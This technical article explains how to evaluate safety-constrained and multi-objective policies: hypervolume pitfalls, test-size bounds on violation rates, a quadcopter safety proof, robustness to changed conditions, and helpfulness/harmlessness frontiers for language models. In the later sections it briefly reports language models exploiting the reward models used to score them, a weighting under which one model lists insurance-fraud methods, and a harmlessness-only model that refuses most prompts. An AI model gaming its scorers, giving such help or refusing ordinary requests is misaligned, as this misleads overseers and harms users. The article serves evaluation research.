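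The following table matches each measure to the question it suits and gives its result for A and B.

| Evaluator's question | Measure | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Which method earns most within one fixed limit? | Best return within the limit | B at a limit of 25 |
| Which does best over a few known limits? | Average best return, with zero for a missed limit | A at 5, 15 and 25; B at 4.2, 12.5 and 20.8 |
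| Which does best if any limit up to a maximum is equally likely? | Normalised hypervolume | A for limits up to 25 |
| Which does best if some limits are likelier than others? | Weighted hypervolume | B for limits from 15 to 25 |
| Which serves users who trade return against cost at an unknown rate? | Expected utility with weighted sums | Nearly tied |
| Which wins at more of those rates? | Share of weights won | A, at 56% of weights |
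| Which policies can users discard? | Share of policies dominated | One of B's two, none of A's |
| Which offers the finer choice of trade-offs? | Sparsity | A |

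## Judging what a frontier says about a deployed policy

Hypervolume scores all of a method's policies together, but a user runs only one of them. Suppose we compare two methods, M and N, using a reference point with a cost of 25 and a return of 0. M's policies have (cost, return) values of (6, 6), (12, 20) and (20, 24), and N's have values of (4, 10) and (10, 13).

| User's cost limit | Best return, M | Best return, N |
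|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 10 |
| 10 | 6 | 13 |
| 15 | 20 | 13 |
| 25 | 24 | 13 |
| Hypervolume | 316 | 255 |

M's hypervolume is 24% larger than N's. But a user with a limit of 10 gets more than twice as much reward with N, and a user with a limit of 5 can't use M at all. M gets more reward only at limits of 12 and above, which neither of these users would accept.

Once a user has chosen a policy, the other policies on the frontier don't affect what their robot does. Adding a policy with a cost of 20 and a return of 30 to M's frontier would raise its hypervolume by 30, but it wouldn't change the behavior of a robot running the policy with a cost of 6.

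### Policies that take the trade-off as an input

The problem is worse when a single policy takes the trade-off as an input, because the user then can't pick from a list of measured results. Jiang and colleagues warn that hypervolume "does not indicate the reliability of single-shot predictions" from such policies, and they add two measures. One is the share of a policy's outputs that none of its other outputs dominates. The other, the ordering score, is a rank correlation that shows whether putting more weight on an objective improves that objective.

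On three resource allocation problems with five objectives each, a method called Pareto Set Learning achieved a large hypervolume, but only 16%, 9% and 22% of its outputs were undominated. At 9%, most users could have entered a different preference and received an allocation from the same policy that was better on at least one objective and worse on none.

On one of the largest problems, with 100 resources and 100 demands, replacing a standard neural network with one that represents the links between resources and demands raised the hypervolume from 7.9 million to 33.7 million but lowered the ordering score from 0.82 to 0.54. The ordering score runs from 0 to 1. If it is a correlation rescaled from its usual range of −1 to 1, then 0.5 means no relationship, and changing the weights would have barely steered the policy in the requested direction. The larger hypervolume is therefore much more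 useful to someone who can measure every output in advance and pick a good one than to someone who has to rely on the weights.

### How much a clean test shows

Even a policy with no violations in testing may fail fairly often in use. Suppose each episode has the same probability $p$ of a violation, independently of the others. The chance of no violations in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

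$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Episodes without a violation | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Hou and colleagues tested each policy for 20 episodes, and the DSRL protocol also uses 20 episodes for each seed and limit. Suppose a delivery robot completes 20 test episodes without a violation and then makes 50 trips a day. At 95% confidence, the test can't rule out violations on about seven trips a day. Bounding the rate at 1 in 1,000, or one trip with a violation every 20 days, would take 2,995 episodes without a violation.

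In simulation, running 2,995 episodes takes less than a tenth of the steps in one of Spoor and colleagues' training runs. But even a good policy, with a true violation rate of 1 in 10,000, has a 26% chance of failing the test by committing at least one violation. An evaluator who wants to allow one violation and still bound the rate at 1 in 1,000 should plan for about 4,740 episodes.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator chose the policy before the test. Suppose a sweep produces 25 policies that each have a violation in 10% of episodes, and the evaluator runs each one for 20 episodes. On average, three of them will show no violations, and there is a 96% chance that at least one will. A policy chosen because it showed no violations therefore needs to be tested on new episodes before the table applies.

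### A clean test supported by a proof

For much rarer failures, testing alone becomes impractical. Bounding the failure rate at 1 in a million takes about 3 million episodes without a failure, which is nearly a year of continuous flight for a drone with 10-second episodes. An evaluator then also needs an argument about how the system works.

Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, combine a test with such an argument. Their simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, has to fly to a point and hover there. The learned policy doesn't control the rotors directly. It picks from a fixed table of gains, which set how strongly a conventional controller corrects errors in position, speed and so on. For each setting $k$ in the table, they prove that a measure of the total error, $V(z) = z^\top P(k)\,z$, satisfies

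$$\dot V \le -\alpha \lVert z \rVert^2 + \beta\, \bar r^2,$$

where $z$ lists the tracking errors, $\bar r$ limits how abruptly the planned path may change, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. When the error is large, the negative term wins and $V$ shrinks. A drone that starts inside a large enough region of small $V$ therefore stays inside it. If this holds for every setting, the learner can't choose an unsafe one, even while exploring.

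They then tested the trained policy, two versions of it that sometimes choose at random, and a fully random policy, for 40 episodes each. None of the 160 episodes ended unsafely. The worst pitch angle was between 0.314 and 0.328 radians (18 to 19 degrees) for all four policies, while average reward ranged from −1,873 for the trained policy to −2,353 for the random one. This supports their claim that safety comes from the table of gains and that learning only improves performance. However, with only 40 episodes per policy, each policy could still end unsafely in up to 7.2% of episodes. Pooling all 160 episodes gives an upper limit of 1.9% for the average rate across the four policies.

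The proof has to cover the rest, but it also has limits. It treats one fixed setting at a time. Because $P(k)$ depends on the setting, each setting has its own safe region, and a drone inside one region may be outside the next when the policy switches. The random policy is a good test of this weakness because it switched about 987 times per 1,000-step episode, and no episode ended unsafely. That makes trouble from switching less likely, but the evidence is again 40 episodes. The proof's equations also omit wind and errors in the estimate of the drone's mass, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a real drone that faces either.

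### When conditions change

The bounds above hold only under the test conditions. A deployed robot may cross a wetter floor, carry a heavier load or develop a worn joint. Teoh and colleagues studied how well agents handle such variation, although their tasks trade off goals such as speed and energy use and have no safety limit. They trained eight multi-objective algorithms on six tasks with five seeds each, except where an algorithm couldn't run on a task. After every training episode, they randomly changed features of the environment, such as the floor's friction, the masses of the robot's body parts or the layout of a maze.

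Each agent was then tested in a fixed set of environments, using the extremes of each range where possible. An agent's score is its normalised ratio to the best known frontier, computed separately for each environment. An agent with a ratio of 1 in every environment would match the specialists trained for each one.

| Task | Best algorithm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | GPI-LS | 0.66 |
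| One-legged hopper | MORL/D SB+PSA | 0.56 |
| Humanoid | MORL/D SB | 0.41 |
| Grid with lava | MORL/D SB | 0.37 |
| Running robot | MORL/D SB+PSA | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros | GPI-LS | 0.07 |

The ratios are averages over the middle half of the results. Teoh and colleagues also left one Super Mario Bros stage out of training. The agents scored close to zero on it, even though it looked like a mixture of stages they had seen.

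These agents were trained under varied conditions, so a policy trained in a single arena may well cope worse. However, a low ratio can also mean that the algorithm never learned to handle many environments at once, even those that were common in training. The ratios therefore don't measure how much a finished policy's performance drops when its conditions change.

Rankings changed considerably from task to task. GPI-LS was the best algorithm at landing the spacecraft, but on the humanoid its plain average was 0.07, against 0.44 for the best algorithm. A user who deploys a robot usually needs to know whether the ranking stays the same when conditions change within one task. The table doesn't show this, because each score combines all the test environments of a task.

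A small example shows how a change of floor could reverse a ranking.

| Policy | Cost and return, dry floor | Cost and return, wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 and 20 | 40 and 12 |
| Slow | 12 and 18 | 14 and 16 |

The fast policy dominates on the dry floor, and the slow one dominates on the wet floor. An evaluator who tests only on the dry floor and deletes dominated policies would discard the slow policy, which is the better one for a wet warehouse. Teoh and colleagues describe a similar failure during training, in algorithms that keep an archive of undominated policies. When the environment varies, the archive fills with policies that did well in easy environments, and those suited to hard ones disappear. Dominated policies are therefore worth keeping until the evaluator has tested them under every condition that matters.

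The best trade-off can also change with the environment. One of the hopper agents takes weights on speed, torso height and energy use as input. On a normal floor, it earned the highest total reward with more weight on speed, which made it lean forward. On a slippery floor, the best weights balanced speed against height and kept it upright. A user who fixed the weights on the normal floor would have kept the agent leaning forward, which causes slipping.

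For this reason, computing a new frontier for each condition can make a method look too good. With a cost limit of 15, the best returns in the example are 20 on the dry floor and 16 on the wet one, but no single policy achieves both. The slow policy gives 18 and 16, and the fast one breaks the limit on the wet floor. Teoh and colleagues define generalisation in two ways. The first requires an algorithm to find every policy that is undominated in at least one environment. The second requires it to find, for each preference, the policy that does best on average over all environments. The second definition fits a user who has to choose a policy before knowing the floor. That user can still benefit from a policy that detects the floor and adapts, but the evaluator should test it as one policy.

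### Frontiers of helpfulness and harmlessness

Researchers also draw frontiers for language models, which have to be helpful without assisting with harmful requests. Both axes usually come from reward models, which are networks trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) guide a larger language model's choice of words with a reward model that takes the user's weights on helpfulness and harmlessness as input. They tested 11 weightings on about 1,500 prompts and scored the answers with two other reward models.

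PARM's hypervolume was 113.38, which is 14.1% higher than the 99.34 of GenARM, an earlier method that trains a separate reward model for each goal. When the same reward models guided a language model with 65 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the gain was 6.1%. Neither percentage measures how much safer the answers were. As in the traffic light comparison, the percentage depends on the reference point, and a larger area can come from improvement on either axis.

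Lin and colleagues also report how well the scores follow the requested weights, using the average of the weighted sum of the two scores. GenARM scored 0.80 on this measure, while MOD scored 2.15 despite its smaller hypervolume of 89.96. PARM was best on both measures. The ranking of GenARM and MOD's variant reversed in the same way with the larger model. The weighted-sum measure also rises when all scores rise, so it doesn't only test how well a method follows the weights, but it does show that a method with a larger hypervolume can serve individual requests worse.

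Each point on these frontiers is an average over many answers. In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) found that with an existing method, MO-ODPO, scores varied widely under a single weighting and overlapped heavily across weightings. An answer requested with most weight on harmlessness could therefore score like one requested with most weight on helpfulness.

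On a task with two goals, the proposed method had both the largest hypervolume and the least scatter. With humour as a third goal, it still had the largest hypervolume, 5.84, but its scatter was 0.44. Rewarded Soups, which blends the parameters of separately trained models, had the least scatter, 0.36, but also the smallest hypervolume, 1.82. The scatter measure can understate variation when the scores rise and fall together, so it helps to plot the individual scores as well.

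### When both axes are learned scores

A collision counter in a simulator can omit some harms, but it counts those it covers exactly. A reward model can also misjudge the harms it is supposed to detect. If training uses the same reward model as the evaluation, the language model can learn to exploit those mistakes, and the plot will show the result as progress on both axes.

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores its models with the same two networks used for training, then checks the results with a different judge. The method, GAPO, rescales each goal's influence on an update so that neither goal dominates, and the paper tests two strengths of rescaling. By the training networks' scores, averaged over both goals, the weaker rescaling did better on one data set (7.70 against 7.24) and slightly worse on the other (11.19 against 11.23). When OpenAI's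 language model GPT-4o judged the answers, the weaker rescaling was clearly better. That evaluation used different prompts, so the change of judge may not explain the whole difference. GPT-4o's judgements may also be wrong, and a sample of human ratings would be a stronger check.

Learned scores also lack a fixed scale. Multiplying an axis by a positive constant can't change a hypervolume ranking, but a nonlinear rescaling can. Suppose every answer from model A scores 5 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and every answer from model B scores 3 on helpfulness and 8 on harmlessness. With the reference point at zero on both axes, their hypervolumes are 25 and 24. Now suppose a different reward model ranks all the answers the same way on helpfulness but reports the square root of each score. The hypervolumes become 11.2 and 13.9, so model B now ranks first. The helpfulness rankings are identical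 under both reward models, so we can't use them to decide which hypervolume ranking is right.

An average harmlessness score can hide harmful answers too. If nine refusals score 13 each and one harmful answer scores −12, the average is still 10.5. Li and colleagues therefore also report the share of harmless answers, which is easier to interpret, although the same network classifies the answers.

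Part of a large hypervolume may come from behaviour that nobody should deploy. Lin and colleagues show that PARM refused a request for help with insurance fraud when all the weight was on harmlessness, but listed ways to commit the fraud when all the weight was on helpfulness. Both settings can extend the frontier. An operator who lets users set the weights therefore has to decide which settings to block, and the evaluator should leave those settings out of the hypervolume.

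### What frontiers are good for

Despite these limits, a frontier makes some failures easy to see. Li and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one only for harmlessness and the other only for helpfulness.

| Model | Helpfulness score | Share of harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 69.24% |
| Trained for harmlessness only | −7.21 | 99.48% |
| Trained for helpfulness only | 9.52 | 38.88% |
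| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 68.35% |
| GAPO, weaker rescaling | 7.48 | 83.82% |

The second model would rank first in a safety report that gave only the last column, even though it refuses most prompts. If the report gave only helpfulness scores, the third would look best, despite giving harmful answers most of the time. Reporting both measures makes it obvious that the second model is too cautious and the third is not cautious enough.

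The comparison also shows when a method stops improving too early. Safe RLHF uses a Lagrange multiplier to maximise helpfulness under a limit on harm. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model was already close to the limit, so the multiplier fell and harmlessness stopped influencing training. GAPO dominates Safe RLHF here, so more safety was available without losing helpfulness. Knowing only that Safe RLHF had met its limit would not reveal this.

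Someone negotiating a limit with a regulator or an insurer can also use a frontier to see how much return they would lose under a stricter one. Tightening the limit from 15 to 10 lowers method M's return from 20 to 6, while method N's stays at 13.

Finally, an evaluator can use frontiers to shorten the list of candidates. On Li and colleagues' test prompts, two other methods dominated Rewarded Soups along its whole frontier, and Lin and colleagues found that Rewarded Soups had the smallest hypervolume in their main comparison. A user who has similar prompts and trusts the scores has little reason to test it further. The frontiers of the other two methods cross, so the choice between them depends on which weighting the user wants.

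### Evidence to collect before deployment

After narrowing the list, the evaluator should test the exact policy that will run. A deployment decision needs at least the following evidence:

- Results for the frozen policy at its chosen setting, on episodes that played no part in choosing it. If the policy takes a cost limit as an input, the results should include the cost it obtains at that limit.
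- A count of serious violations and the number of episodes behind it, with enough episodes to bound the rate that the user considers acceptable.
- Results for the same policy under changed friction, loads, sensor errors and other plausible conditions, with the worst condition reported separately. For a robot, these should include trials on the real machine, starting at low speed or behind barriers.
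- A measure of harm that training did not use, such as human review of recorded episodes or answers. Reviewers should also look for harms that the cost signal omits.
- For a safety proof, a list of its assumptions and a test of each one that could fail in use.
- A test of the fallback, such as an emergency stop, because the damage from a violation depends on what happens next.
- A rule about who may change the policy's settings and within what range.
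- A plan for counting violations after release, with a threshold for withdrawing the policy. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of two or more violations in the first 200 episodes is under 2%, so two early violations would be good grounds for stopping.
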